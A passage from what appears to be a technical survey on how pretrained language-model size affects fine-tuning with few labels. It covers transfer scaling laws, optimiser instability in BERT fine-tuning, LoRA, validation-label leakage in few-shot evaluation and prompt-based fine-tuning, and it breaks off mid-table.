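where $N$ is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary and token positions. For models that had pre-trained on text, $k$ was about 19,000, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38.

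For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

$$D_T \approx 19{,}000 \times 9.7 \times 770 \approx 140 \text{ million characters}$$

That is about 470 times the Python that the model saw. Hernandez and colleagues estimate roughly 1,000 times from the measured curves, so the formula underestimates the figure by a factor of about two here.

The two exponents determine how much more data would have the same effect on $D_T$ as a larger model. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies $D_T$ by $10^{0.38} \approx 2.4$, and increasing the Python data a hundredfold multiplies it by $100^{0.18} \approx 2.3$. The exact equivalent of a tenfold increase in model size is $10^{0.38/0.18}$, or about 130 times the data, which the paper rounds to 100 because $\beta$ is about twice $\alpha$.

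This exchange rate is so high partly because extra Python adds little effective data. The team also pre-trained models on an equal mix of English and code in other programming languages. For these models, increasing size multiplied the effective data by the same factor as before ($\beta$ was still 0.38), but extra Python added less ($\alpha$ fell to 0.096). Ten times the parameters would therefore increase the effective data as much as about 9,000 times the Python.

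Equal amounts of effective data produce equal losses only when data is the bottleneck. In that case, the loss of a model trained from scratch depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size. Hernandez and colleagues saw this when they kept the Python dataset fixed and made the models larger. Models trained from scratch soon stopped improving because they had already learned what they could from the data, but pre-trained models continued to improve because larger ones transferred more from their pre-training on English.

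The team then extrapolated the formula to the few-shot setting. A model the size of GPT-3 that has seen one character of Python would have the equivalent of about 370 million characters, and 300 characters of examples would multiply this by 2.8. Hernandez and colleagues call this analysis "relatively speculative". It extends the formula to models a hundred times larger and datasets 100,000 times smaller than those they tested, and it treats examples in a prompt as if the model had fine-tuned on them. Their results for small datasets were also less reliable, because training ended before the learning rate warm-up was complete.

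Even if the extrapolation holds, the formula predicts only that larger models do better with few examples, not that they get proportionally more out of them. A large model would start with more effective data than a small one, but the 300 characters would multiply both amounts by the same factor of 2.8, because that factor is $300^{0.18}$ and does not depend on model size $N$.

The exponents may not apply to other kinds of data. Barnett notes in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) that Hernandez and colleagues tested only transfer from English to Python. Barnett fine-tuned a single 2.8-billion-parameter model on five datasets and fitted a scaling law for the loss itself. The exponent for the amount of fine-tuning data ranged from 0.059 for mathematics papers to 0.228 for a cat's genome. If the benefit of extra data varies this much, the amount of extra data needed to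 match the benefit of a larger model probably does too, though Barnett did not vary model size.

*How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) reports the opposite effect of size on transfer. On six tasks with heart recordings, the exponent for model size was negative, so pre-training saved relatively more data for smaller models. But larger pre-trained models did not necessarily score worse. $D_T$ compares each pre-trained model with one of the same size trained from scratch, so it can shrink because larger models also do well when trained from scratch.

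With a very large dataset, pre-training can make a small model worse. Hernandez and colleagues found that when their one-million-parameter models were trained on more than about 100 million characters of Python, they reached a lower loss starting from scratch than starting from pre-trained weights. They call this "ossification" and suggest that the pre-trained weights were a bad starting point that the small models could not recover from. Better training settings might have fixed the problem, but they did not investigate this. If the effect is real, comparing pre-trained models on a huge dataset could overstate the benefit of size, because pre-training would hurt only the small ones.

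### A law in which size and examples multiply

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted a formula for the loss after fine-tuning. They used decoders with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters and trained them to translate or summarise text. The formula is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $D$ is now the number of fine-tuning examples and $E$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ or $D$ becomes. The Greek letters have swapped roles, so here $\alpha$ belongs to model size and $\beta$ to data. Each of the last three columns gives $\alpha$ and then $\beta$.

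| Task | Examples when training all weights | All weights | Soft prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 100,000 to 4.5 million | 0.52, 0.15 | 0.40, 0.051 | 0.36, 0.081 |
| English–Chinese translation | 1 to 25 million | 0.34, 0.14 | 0.33, 0.015 | 0.31, 0.025 |
| Summarisation | 100,000 to 900,000 | 0.24, 0.087 | 0.10, 0.025 | 0.11, 0.030 |

The soft prompt and LoRA experiments used between 8,000 and 100,000 examples. The exponent for model size is larger than the exponent for data in all nine cases. When training changes all the weights, doubling the model's size reduces the loss as much as using about 11 times as many examples for German, 5 times for Chinese and 7 times for summarisation. For Python, the exponents from Hernandez and colleagues give about 4 times.

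The formula also predicts how the gain from size changes with the number of examples. If the small model has $N_s$ parameters and the large one has $N_l$, subtracting one loss from the other removes $E$ and leaves

$$L(N_s, D) - L(N_l, D) = \frac{A}{D^{\beta}} \left( \frac{1}{N_s^{\alpha}} - \frac{1}{N_l^{\alpha}} \right)$$

The part in brackets does not depend on $D$. The factor in front of it grows as $D$ shrinks, so the larger model's absolute advantage is greatest when examples are scarce. With the published constants for German, moving from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.17 with 4.5 million examples and by 0.29 with 100,000. Extrapolating the formula to 30 examples gives a drop of about 1.0. The larger model's loss above $E$ is always about a third of the smaller model's, so its relative advantage stays the same.

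Experiments with few labels show the opposite pattern for classic fine-tuning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on MNLI, the gap between the two sizes of RoBERTa grew with the number of labels.

The conflict is less serious than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues never fitted their formula to tens of examples. Their smallest dataset had 8,000 examples, and they used at least 100,000 when training all the weights. The formula must also fail when $D$ is small enough, because it predicts an infinite loss at $D = 0$, where a real model's loss is finite.

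A translation example can also give the model much more to learn from than an MNLI example, because a reference translation can contain dozens of tokens, while an MNLI label is a single choice among three. The decoders kept the word-prediction layer from their pre-training, so they did not have to train a randomly initialized output layer. Loss can improve while accuracy stays at chance, so a scaling law for loss may not describe accuracy.

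Training on very few examples means repeating each one many times. According to *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), this repetition makes fine-tuning on limited data behave quite differently from pre-training. This is another reason not to extrapolate a smooth curve from millions of examples down to thirty.

Even within the tested range, the prediction depends on multiplying the two terms. Zhang and colleagues also tried an additive formula, with separate terms for size and data, in which the gain from size is the same for any number of examples. The multiplicative version predicted held-out results better on all three tasks when training changed all the weights, with an average error of 0.0052 against 0.012 for German. Averaged over the three training methods, though, the additive version was slightly better for summarisation. Both versions predicted the 16-billion-parameter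 model's results poorly on Chinese with soft prompts and LoRA. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to having only four smaller sizes to fit and to unstable pre-training of the largest model.

The work on Python gives some independent support for multiplying the effects of model size and data. Hernandez and colleagues suggest inserting $D_T$ into an existing formula for pre-training loss. When data is the bottleneck, the predicted loss is roughly a power of $D_T$, and therefore roughly a power of model size times a power of the amount of data. They could not test this properly because the formula did not fit their models trained from scratch well enough.

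### Model shape

Networks with the same number of parameters can have many narrow layers or fewer, wider ones. Tay and colleagues compared standard T5 models with narrower ones that had more layers. The table pairs them, with the standard model first. The encoder and the decoder each have the number of layers listed.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Pre-training loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
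| T5-large | 738M | 24 | 1.605 | 82.9 |
| Deeper T5-base | 621M | 36 | 1.626 | 82.9 |
| T5-XL | 2.9B | 24 | 1.487 | 84.4 |
| Deeper T5-large | 1.1B | 36 | 1.564 | 85.3 |
| T5-XXL | 11.3B | 24 | 1.430 | 85.2 |
| Deeper T5-XL | 3.8B | 32 | 1.500 | 85.4 |

In each pair, the deeper model is smaller and has a higher pre-training loss, but scores at least as well after fine-tuning. The 1.1-billion-parameter model matches T5-XXL, which is ten times its size. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points are too small to show that the deeper models are better, but the results show that a lower pre-training loss doesn't always lead to a higher score.

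These results matter for comparing large T5 models, because T5-large, T5-XL and T5-XXL all have 24 layers and differ mainly in the width of one part of each layer. If extra width is a poor use of parameters, a small gain from T5-XL to T5-XXL is better evidence about that design than about size in general. The Ettin encoders similarly stop getting deeper at 400 million parameters. The 1B model is only wider, and its GLUE average is just 0.8 points higher. Its shorter pre-training and GLUE scores already near their ceiling could also explain that small gain.

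*Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) describes earlier work in which shape mattered less. Neither the pre-training loss of encoders nor their MNLI accuracy after fine-tuning depended strongly on it. Tay and colleagues accept that a tiny model will not beat a very large one, whatever its shape. They claim that shape can reverse the expected order among models of fairly similar size.

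### Items on which the larger model does worse

A larger model can have a higher average without being better on every item. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) compared five sizes of BERT, from BERT-mini with 4 layers to BERT-large with 24, on MNLI, SST-2 and QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing.

Individual predictions are noisy, so comparing one small model with one large one would not answer the question. Two copies of BERT-base that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning disagreed on about 8% of MNLI items, although their accuracies differed by just 0.1 points. Zhong and colleagues therefore pre-trained each size ten times and fine-tuned each of those models five times on each task. For every test item, they calculated the fraction of the 50 models of a given size that answered correctly.

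Small models would still beat large ones on some items by luck. To estimate how many, the team formed two groups that each contained half of the small models and half of the large ones, so any difference between the groups had to be chance. On 4.2% of MNLI items, BERT-large's accuracy was at least 40 percentage points lower than BERT-mini's. The mixed groups differed by that much on only about 0.35% of items. BERT-large is therefore truly worse on at least about 4% of MNLI items, even though its overall accuracy is 10 points higher. Across the three tasks, it was worse on at least 1–4% of items, while its overall accuracy was 2–10 points higher.

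Wrong labels explain part of the larger model's losses, since a better model will disagree with a wrong label more often. One of the researchers checked the labels of MNLI items that BERT-mini almost always got right and BERT-large almost always got wrong. These were mixed with ordinary items, and the researcher didn't know which were which. The label was clearly correct for 66% of the first group and 86% of the ordinary items. So most of the losses were real mistakes by the larger model, but the team found no pattern in them.

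Zhong and colleagues also divided the error on MNLI into a part that persists across runs, a part that varies with the pre-training seed and a part that varies with the fine-tuning seed. From BERT-mini to BERT-large, the persistent part fell from 20.3 to 11.1 percentage points and the pre-training part from 1.7 to 0.7. The fine-tuning part rose from 3.6 to 4.3, so larger models were more sensitive to the fine-tuning seed, but with full supervision this added less than a point to BERT-large's error.

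## Why classic fine-tuning wastes extra size when labels are few

A larger pre-trained model has better features, but classic fine-tuning connects them to the task through a head whose weights start out random. The head soon learns to use the features when there are thousands of labels, but with only thirty, training can fail, the labels may leave too many weights undetermined, or the random head may damage the features before it has learned to use them. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from datasets with 1,000 labels or more, so it may not fully apply to thirty.

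### One training run on thirty labels

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes BERT-large on MNLI with ten labelled pairs per class. The head has three rows of 1,024 random weights. The score for class $c$ is $w_c \cdot h$, where $w_c is the row for that class and $h$ is the vector for the text. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) followed the standard practice of drawing such weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. Weights this small make the first predictions close to a third for each class.

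Training compares each predicted probability $p_c$ with the label $y_c$, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With the usual loss, the gradients for the head and for the text vector are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = (p_c - y_c)\,h \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\,w_c$$

The gradient for the head is useful from the start because it moves the correct class's row towards the text vector. The gradient for the text vector, which passes down into the pre-trained layers, is much less useful. It pushes the vector towards the correct class's row and away from the other two, but all three rows are still random, so the encoder starts to rearrange its features to suit an arbitrary head.

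The head changes slowly. Adam, the usual optimiser, scales its steps so that each weight moves by at most roughly the learning rate per update. At a learning rate of 0.00002, a common choice for BERT-large, 20 updates can move a head weight by about 0.0004, or 2% of its typical starting size. The scores can still change noticeably because all 1,024 weights in a row can shift together. But the rows stay close to their random starting values, so most of the fitting probably comes from changes to the encoder.

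Finally, the researcher has to decide when to stop training. If they hold out 10 of the 30 labeled examples, the accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 16 points when the true accuracy is near 50%, which is far too noisy for choosing between checkpoints. If they train on all 30, they have to fix the length of training in advance.

### Why some runs fail completely

Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times across four tasks. Within each task they changed only two random seeds, one for the head's starting weights and one for the order of the training examples. They tried every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on three tasks with 2,500 to 8,600 labels, and every combination of 15 seeds of each kind on SST-2, which has 67,000 labels. Scores on the three smaller tasks had standard deviations of 6 to 10 points, compared with 0.3 on SST-2. Some runs on the smaller tasks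 did no better than always giving the most common answer. The two seeds mattered about equally, although the head contains only 0.0006% of the model's weights.

Some starting heads also seem to be better than others. One was the best on two tasks, second best on another and third best on SST-2. This consistency is more convincing than the paper's significance tests, which compare the best and worst seeds, chosen by their results. Even if 25 seeds were equally good, such a test would typically give a p-value around 0.005, so the 0.007 that the paper reports for heads on one task is not evidence of a difference.

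Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) examined failed fine-tuning runs in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*. The training loss stayed close to 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both classes a probability of one half, so these models had not learned their training labels, let alone memorised them. The gradients stayed large in the top layers but almost vanished in the lower ones, so most of the network barely changed.

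A small dataset can cause such failures just by making training shorter. Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 labels and trained for the usual three epochs, and many more runs failed. When they trained on the same 1,000 labels for as many updates as on the full dataset, only one run failed across the three tasks, though accuracy was still lower than with all the labels.

The optimiser makes short runs riskier. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so the original algorithm corrects them, but the version released with BERT leaves this correction out. With the usual settings, update $t$ is then too large by a factor of

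$$\frac{1 - 0.9^t}{\sqrt{1 - 0.999^t}}$$

This factor is 3.2 at the first update, peaks at about 6.6 around the twelfth, and falls to 1.3 by the thousandth. In a run of 20 updates, every step is therefore several times the intended size. Full training on MNLI takes tens of thousands of updates, so the error hardly matters there. *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that when BERT-large was fine-tuned on RTE with 50 seeds, 48% of runs without the correction scored below 55%, close to guessing.

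Mosbach and colleagues propose restoring the correction, keeping the learning rate small and training for 20 epochs instead of three. The table shows their means and standard deviations over 25 seeds. MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. CoLA tests whether it can tell if a sentence is grammatical, on a scale where 0 is chance.

| Task | Labels | Standard recipe | Correction and 20 epochs |
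|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,491 | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 67.3 ± 2.7 |
| MRPC | 3,669 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 90.3 ± 0.8 |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

Zhang and colleagues tested longer training with only 1,000 labels. They also tried resetting some of BERT-large's top layers to random weights before fine-tuning, because those layers may be too specialised for predicting masked words. All the runs in the next table use the corrected optimiser. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

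| Task, 1,000 labels | Three epochs | Longer training | New top layers, three epochs | New top layers, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 52.2 ± 4.2 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 68.8 ± 0.5 |
| QNLI | 78.6 ± 2.0 | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 81.9 ± 0.5 | 82.1 ± 0.3 |
| QQP | 74.0 ± 2.7 | 77.4 ± 0.8 | 77.2 ± 0.7 | 77.6 ± 0.6 |
| SST-2 | 89.7 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 0.5 | 90.8 ± 0.4 | 91.2 ± 0.5 |

On MNLI, longer training alone adds 15 points with the same training labels. But Zhang and colleagues used another 1,000 labels to choose the length of training and the number of layers to replace, bringing the total to 2,000. The remedies also don't work for every model. ELECTRA-large, another encoder, still had a standard deviation of about 20 points on CoLA with the corrected optimiser, with or without new top layers.

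### Does BERT-large beat BERT-base once training works?

Failed runs seem to be a bigger problem in larger models. Mosbach and colleagues report finding no instability in BERT-base, which they say matches earlier studies. Depth may be one reason, because the gradient passes through 24 layers in BERT-large and 12 in BERT-base, but they did not test this.

Failed runs can make a better model look worse. On CoLA, BERT-large averaged 45.6 under the standard recipe, with a standard deviation of 25.6. If a quarter of its runs scored zero and the rest scored about 61, the mean and standard deviation would be almost the same. A smaller model that always scored 50 would then have a higher average, even though three quarters of the larger model's runs scored higher than 50.

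Neither stability study shows whether BERT-large outperforms BERT-base once these problems are fixed. Mosbach and colleagues did not report their BERT-base scores, and Zhang and colleagues tested only large models. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large after training each on 30 labels for about 3,200 updates, nearly the same number as in Mosbach's recipe for RTE.

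Even with that much training, the two sizes tied on MNLI at 30 labels, and the larger one was clearly better only at 500. Failed optimisation can explain why large models do badly on a few thousand labels under the standard recipe, but it probably doesn't explain the tie at 30.

### Too many weights for the labels

A model with too many weights for its data should fit the training labels but do badly on new text, so a run that never fits its training labels has a different problem. Successful runs also show little sign of overfitting. Mosbach and colleagues compared 450 fine-tuned copies of BERT-large on RTE and found that accuracy on new examples did not fall even when training loss was as low as 0.00001.

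With 30 labels, the concern is more specific. The head has to find a direction in a space of 1,024 dimensions that separates the classes, and each label provides only a noisy hint. As a simple illustration, suppose the text vectors of two classes form round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Their centres are a distance $\delta$ apart. The head uses the direction between the two class averages in the training set. With vectors of $d$ numbers and $n$ labels per class, its accuracy on new text is approximately

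$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta^2}{2\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2d/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term $2d/n$ comes from the noise in the two averages. The table compares a small model that has vectors of 768 numbers and $\delta = 4$ with a large one that has vectors of 1,024 numbers and separates the classes slightly better, with $\delta = 4.3$.

| Total labels | Small model | Large model |
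|---|---|---|
| 30 | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| 100 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| 500 | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| Unlimited | 97.7% | 98.4% |

With unlimited labels, the large model makes about 30% fewer errors than the small one. With 30 labels, it loses almost all of this advantage because the estimated direction is too noisy for the better separation to reduce errors much. Training doesn't fail, and neither model's features get worse.

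Real text vectors do not form round clouds. They vary much more in some directions than in others, so the effective number of dimensions may be far below 1,024. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured a related quantity for the whole network. They trained only $d$ numbers, $\theta_d$, and used a fixed random projection $P$ to turn these into changes to all the pre-trained weights $\theta_0$:

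$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta_d)$$

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trainable parameters, $d$, that reaches 90% of the full fine-tuning score. These $d$ parameters also control the randomly initialized head. The table shows results when the method can scale its changes separately for each layer.

| Model | MRPC, 3,700 labels | QQP, 363,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
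| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

In both families, the larger model needs fewer numbers. The one exception is MRPC without the separate scaling for each layer, where the intrinsic dimension rises from 1,861 for BERT-base to 2,493 for BERT-large. Across more than a dozen pre-trained models, Aghajanyan and colleagues still found a strong overall decline in intrinsic dimension as model size increased. A larger model seems to need a simpler change to learn a task, even though it has more weights.

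This is good evidence that the number of parameters is not what hurts large models, but it doesn't show that they need fewer labels. The 90% target is also easier to reach than it sounds. If a model scores 88% on MRPC, its target is about 79%, and always giving the most common answer scores nearly 70%.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also derive a bound in which the gap between training error and test error is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of labels. For RoBERTa-large on MRPC, with $d = 207$ and 3,700 labels, $\sqrt{d/m}$ is about 0.24. With 30 labels it would be 2.6. The bound's constant is unknown, but an error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is unlikely to guarantee anything useful at 30 labels. It also covers only models trained through the projection, not ordinary fine-tuning.

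### What a random head does to good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed how a random head can damage the layers below it. In their simplified model, a matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into features, and a head $v$ turns the features into a prediction. The gradient for the features is

$$\nabla_B\,(v^\top B x - y)^2 = 2\,(v^\top B x - y)\,v\,x^\top$$

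Because $v$ is random at first, the features move in arbitrary directions. The factor $x^\top$ limits these changes to input directions that appear in the training data. The head adapts to the changed features, but the features for other kinds of input stay as they were, so the head no longer matches them.

For this linear model, Kumar and colleagues prove that fine-tuning from a random head always leaves some error on unfamiliar inputs, even if the pre-trained features are perfect. Training the head alone first and then the whole model avoids that error. They also test the idea on image models, using ten changes between training and test data, such as from sketches to photographs.

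| Method | Accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Training only the head | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Training the head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

On one dataset of animal pictures, training the head first reduced the movement of the features, as predicted, by a factor of nearly 20. Full fine-tuning was also predicted to move the features of familiar images much more than those of changed images, but it moved them only about 13% more.

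These training sets had at least 20,000 images, so the experiments don't show what happens with 30 labels. The argument may apply even more strongly with so few, because 30 examples cover so few input directions that even ordinary test items are unfamiliar. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier image study in which training only the head sometimes beat full fine-tuning when there were very few examples. In that study, full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than about 30 examples per class.

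Recent results on text are consistent with that threshold. Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, 2026) adapted RoBERTa-large to 11 text classification tasks with 64 training labels each, or about 32 per class for the eight two-class tasks. Full fine-tuning averaged 87.8%, while a classifier trained on the unchanged last layer averaged 77.3%. If feature distortion were the main problem with this many labels, leaving the features unchanged should have worked better. The researchers used a large labelled set to choose the settings for both methods.

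The last layer may not have very good features to protect. Zhang and colleagues improved BERT-large by replacing its top layers with random weights, which is hard to explain if random weights near the output are the main source of harm. In *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2021) also found a problem near the top. Small disturbances faded in BERT-large's lower layers but became unpredictable in the higher ones. Training the model to resist such disturbances raised its RTE score from 70.1 to 73.3.

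Distortion might still hurt larger models more. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, fine-tuning does worst relative to training only the head when the pre-trained features are very good, and larger models usually have better features. But they did not compare model sizes, and the text experiments do not settle what happens with 5 or 10 labels per class.

### Do low-rank adapters remove the problem?

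The number of trainable weights doesn't seem to be the main problem, because LoRA cuts that number sharply but improves average accuracy only slightly. In the version that Uddin and colleagues used on RoBERTa-large, the low-rank correction has about 786,000 weights, roughly 450 times fewer than the full model. They trained on 16 labels per class and used another 16 per class to choose settings. Averaged over their 17 datasets, LoRA scored 77.4% and full fine-tuning 76.5%. LoRA scored higher on 13 of the 17, including a 5.5-point gain on SST-2, but it scored 3.4 points lower on CoLA.

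Training fewer weights therefore helps only a little. Prompt-based fine-tuning, which trains every weight but needs no new head, averaged 81.6%. LoRA still trains a new head from random weights, and in a two-class task with 32 training labels, its correction has about 25,000 weights per label. The test does not rule out a benefit from a much smaller correction.

LoRA isn't clearly more stable either. With 512 to 8,192 labels, 20 of 264 LoRA runs scored about the same as always giving the most common answer, compared with 4 of 264 full fine-tuning runs. After Uddin and colleagues chose the better learning rate for each seed, only one failed LoRA run remained.

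Small differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning may come from the learning rate alone. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained the 400-million-parameter Ettin encoder to recognise unsafe prompts from about 29,000 labels, with up to 15 seeds. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points at standard learning rates, but the two were equivalent when the team tuned the learning rate the same way for both. Uddin's team tried only two learning rates per method in their main experiments.

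Szep and colleagues conclude from the literature that LoRA and similar methods often match or beat full fine-tuning with fewer than 100,000 examples, and that the difference narrows as models grow. Alderete and colleagues are more sceptical, citing a comparison with stricter validation and 10 to 20 seeds in which LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. Uddin and Alderete each tested only one encoder size, so their experiments don't show whether LoRA helps a larger encoder make better use of 10 to 100 labels.

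### Choosing settings without spare labels

Many few-shot scores depend on labels that are not included in the reported label count. Perez and colleagues call a method "tuned" few-shot learning if researchers choose its settings on a large validation set, and "true" few-shot learning if they choose them using only the few training labels. They tested the difference on ADAPET, a prompt-based method, with 32 labels for each of eight language tasks and 16 combinations of two settings, one of which was when to stop training.

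| How to choose the settings | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best combination on validation labels | 77.2 |
| Random choice | 73.9 |
| Minimum description length, using only the 32 labels | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation, using only the 32 labels | 73.0 |
| Worst combination | 69.4 |

Cross-validation repeatedly trains on part of the 32 labels and tests on the rest. The minimum description length method tests on each part after training only on the parts before it. Neither method beat a random choice, though the differences between these three rows are within the noise. Validation labels therefore added about 4 points to the apparent few-shot score. The older method of Schick and Schütze scored 74.1, and ADAPET seemed clearly better than it only with validation labels.

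32 labels are too few to choose good settings reliably. An accuracy of 80% measured on 32 examples has a standard error of about 7 points, while the best settings were only about 3 points better than average. In a preliminary analysis, Perez and colleagues found that choosing better-than-average settings probably takes several thousand examples.

Choosing the best random seed inflates scores in the same way. The best of the 625 RTE runs by Dodge and colleagues scored 77.3, compared with about 70 in earlier work with the same model. They chose that run using the same 277 validation examples they scored it on, so part of the improvement is luck.

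Tuning can also distort comparisons between model sizes. Perez and colleagues gave nine GPT models five examples in the prompt and tried different wordings. Scores were 5 to 7 points higher on average when they chose the wording using held-out labels instead of those five examples. That was often enough for a smaller model to beat a larger one whose wording was chosen without the extra labels. Choosing with only the five examples also became less reliable as models grew. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording only 21% of the time and sometimes chose one that did far worse than average. The researchers suggest that larger models may need larger validation sets, although this experiment tested prompts rather than new heads.

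A fixed recipe avoids the need to choose settings, but developing the recipe can itself use labels. Mosbach and colleagues compared 18 combinations of settings on RTE's development set before recommending theirs. Under the rules Perez and colleagues propose, a few-shot study on RTE could not simply adopt that recipe, because the study would benefit indirectly from the development set's labels.

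## How posing the task as a prompt changes the pattern

Prompt-based fine-tuning avoids the problems of a randomly initialized head by reusing the layer that predicted words in pre-training. With 30 MNLI labels, it turned the tie between RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large into a 9-point lead for the larger model. Soft prompts, which leave the model's weights frozen, behave differently, and some tasks do not suit a prompt.

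### One update with invented scores

Take the review "No reason to watch it. It was ___." Let $h$ be the encoder's vector at the blank and $w_v$ the row of the word-prediction layer for word $v$. The word's score is then $s(v) = w_v \cdot h$. With only two label words, the softmax over their scores simplifies to

$$q(\text{positive} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_{\text{great}} - w_{\text{terrible}}) \cdot h}}$$

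This is an ordinary two-class head whose weights, $w_{\text{great}} - w_{\text{terrible}}$, pre-training has already set.

The table shows invented scores before and after one training step on this review, whose label is negative.

| | "great" | "terrible" | "boring" | Probability of negative | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| After | 3.7 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

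The prediction was right before any training, and the step made it more confident. The score for "boring", which is not a label word, changed only as a side effect.

The step also gives the encoder a more useful training signal than a random head would. The gradient for $h$ is $0.27\,(w_{\text{great}} - w_{\text{terrible}})$, so training moves $h$ towards "terrible" and away from "great".

### The score before any training

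An encoder pretrained on text containing millions of opinions can often fill in a prompt's blank sensibly without any labeled examples. With Gao and colleagues' templates, RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning scored 83.6 on SST-2 and 50.8 on MNLI, compared with 50.9 and 32.7 for always giving the most common answer. But it scored at chance on RTE (51.3) and Subj (51.4).

This starting score should improve with model size, because the prompt turns the task into predicting a missing word, which larger models do better. *ELECTRA is a Zero-Shot Learner, Too* (Ni and Kao, 2022) measured it in three model families, at two sizes each. Each average in the table covers eight sets of scores, which mix accuracy with other measures.

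| Model | SST-2, base | SST-2, large | Single-sentence average, base | Single-sentence average, large | Sentence-pair average, base | Sentence-pair average, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.1 | 60.1 | 46.4 | 45.5 | 39.3 | 43.0 |
| RoBERTa | 77.8 | 83.6 | 51.6 | 54.0 | 46.1 | 45.3 |
| ELECTRA | 81.0 | 90.1 | 56.2 | 62.5 | 48.6 | 53.3 |

Only ELECTRA improves in every column. RoBERTa's small drop on sentence pairs comes from one task, STS-B, in which models rate how similar two sentences are on a continuous scale. Without it, the larger RoBERTa leads by 1.6 points. BERT-large's 6-point loss on SST-2 is harder to interpret because the model's score depends heavily on the prompt's wording. It scored 60.1 with "It was ___" and 68.3 with "This movie is ___". Comparing two sizes on a single template can therefore easily rank them in the wrong order.

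### What a prompt is worth in labels

Gao and colleagues call their method LM-BFF. The table shows its results with RoBERTa-large and hand-written prompts, using 16 training labels per class.

| Task | No labels, prompt | Classic fine-tuning | Prompt-based fine-tuning | Classic, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 92.7 | 95.0 |
| SNLI | 49.5 | 48.4 | 77.2 | 92.6 |
| MNLI | 50.8 | 45.8 | 68.3 | 89.8 |
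| RTE | 51.3 | 54.4 | 69.1 | 80.9 |
| Subj | 51.4 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 97.0 |
| TREC | 32.0 | 88.8 | 84.8 | 97.4 |

On the first three tasks, an untrained prompt beats a model trained classically on 32 or 48 labels, which suggests that prompting helps by giving the model a good start. Subj fits this explanation, since the prompt starts at chance there and ends up barely ahead. On RTE, the prompt also starts at chance, but it finishes almost 15 points ahead of classic fine-tuning. A good start therefore can't be the only benefit, and prompting may also steer training in a more useful direction.

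Results on SST-2 and SNLI probably slightly overstate the advantage of prompts, because Gao and colleagues used both datasets to develop the method. The advantage also shrinks with more labels. On SNLI, prompts and classic fine-tuning converged at around 256 labels per class (768 in total). In the 2026 comparison by Uddin and colleagues, prompts were still about 5 points ahead at 16 labels per class.

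Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured the advantage in labels. They trained RoBERTa-large both ways on a range of dataset sizes, from 10 labels to the full set, in 1,892 runs. If a model with a new head needs 300 labels to reach 60% accuracy and one with a prompt needs 50, the prompt is worth 250 labels at that accuracy. Averaging over all the accuracies that both methods reach, from $a_0$ to $a_1$, gives

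$$\text{advantage} = \frac{1}{a_1 - a_0} \int_{a_0}^{a_1} \left[ n_{\text{head}}(a) - n_{\text{prompt}}(a) \right] da$$

where $n(a)$ is the number of labels a method needs to reach accuracy $a$. As a control, they replaced the label words with random first names, which tell the model nothing about the classes until it has trained. The ranges come from leaving out individual runs.

| Task | Prompt over new head | First names over new head |
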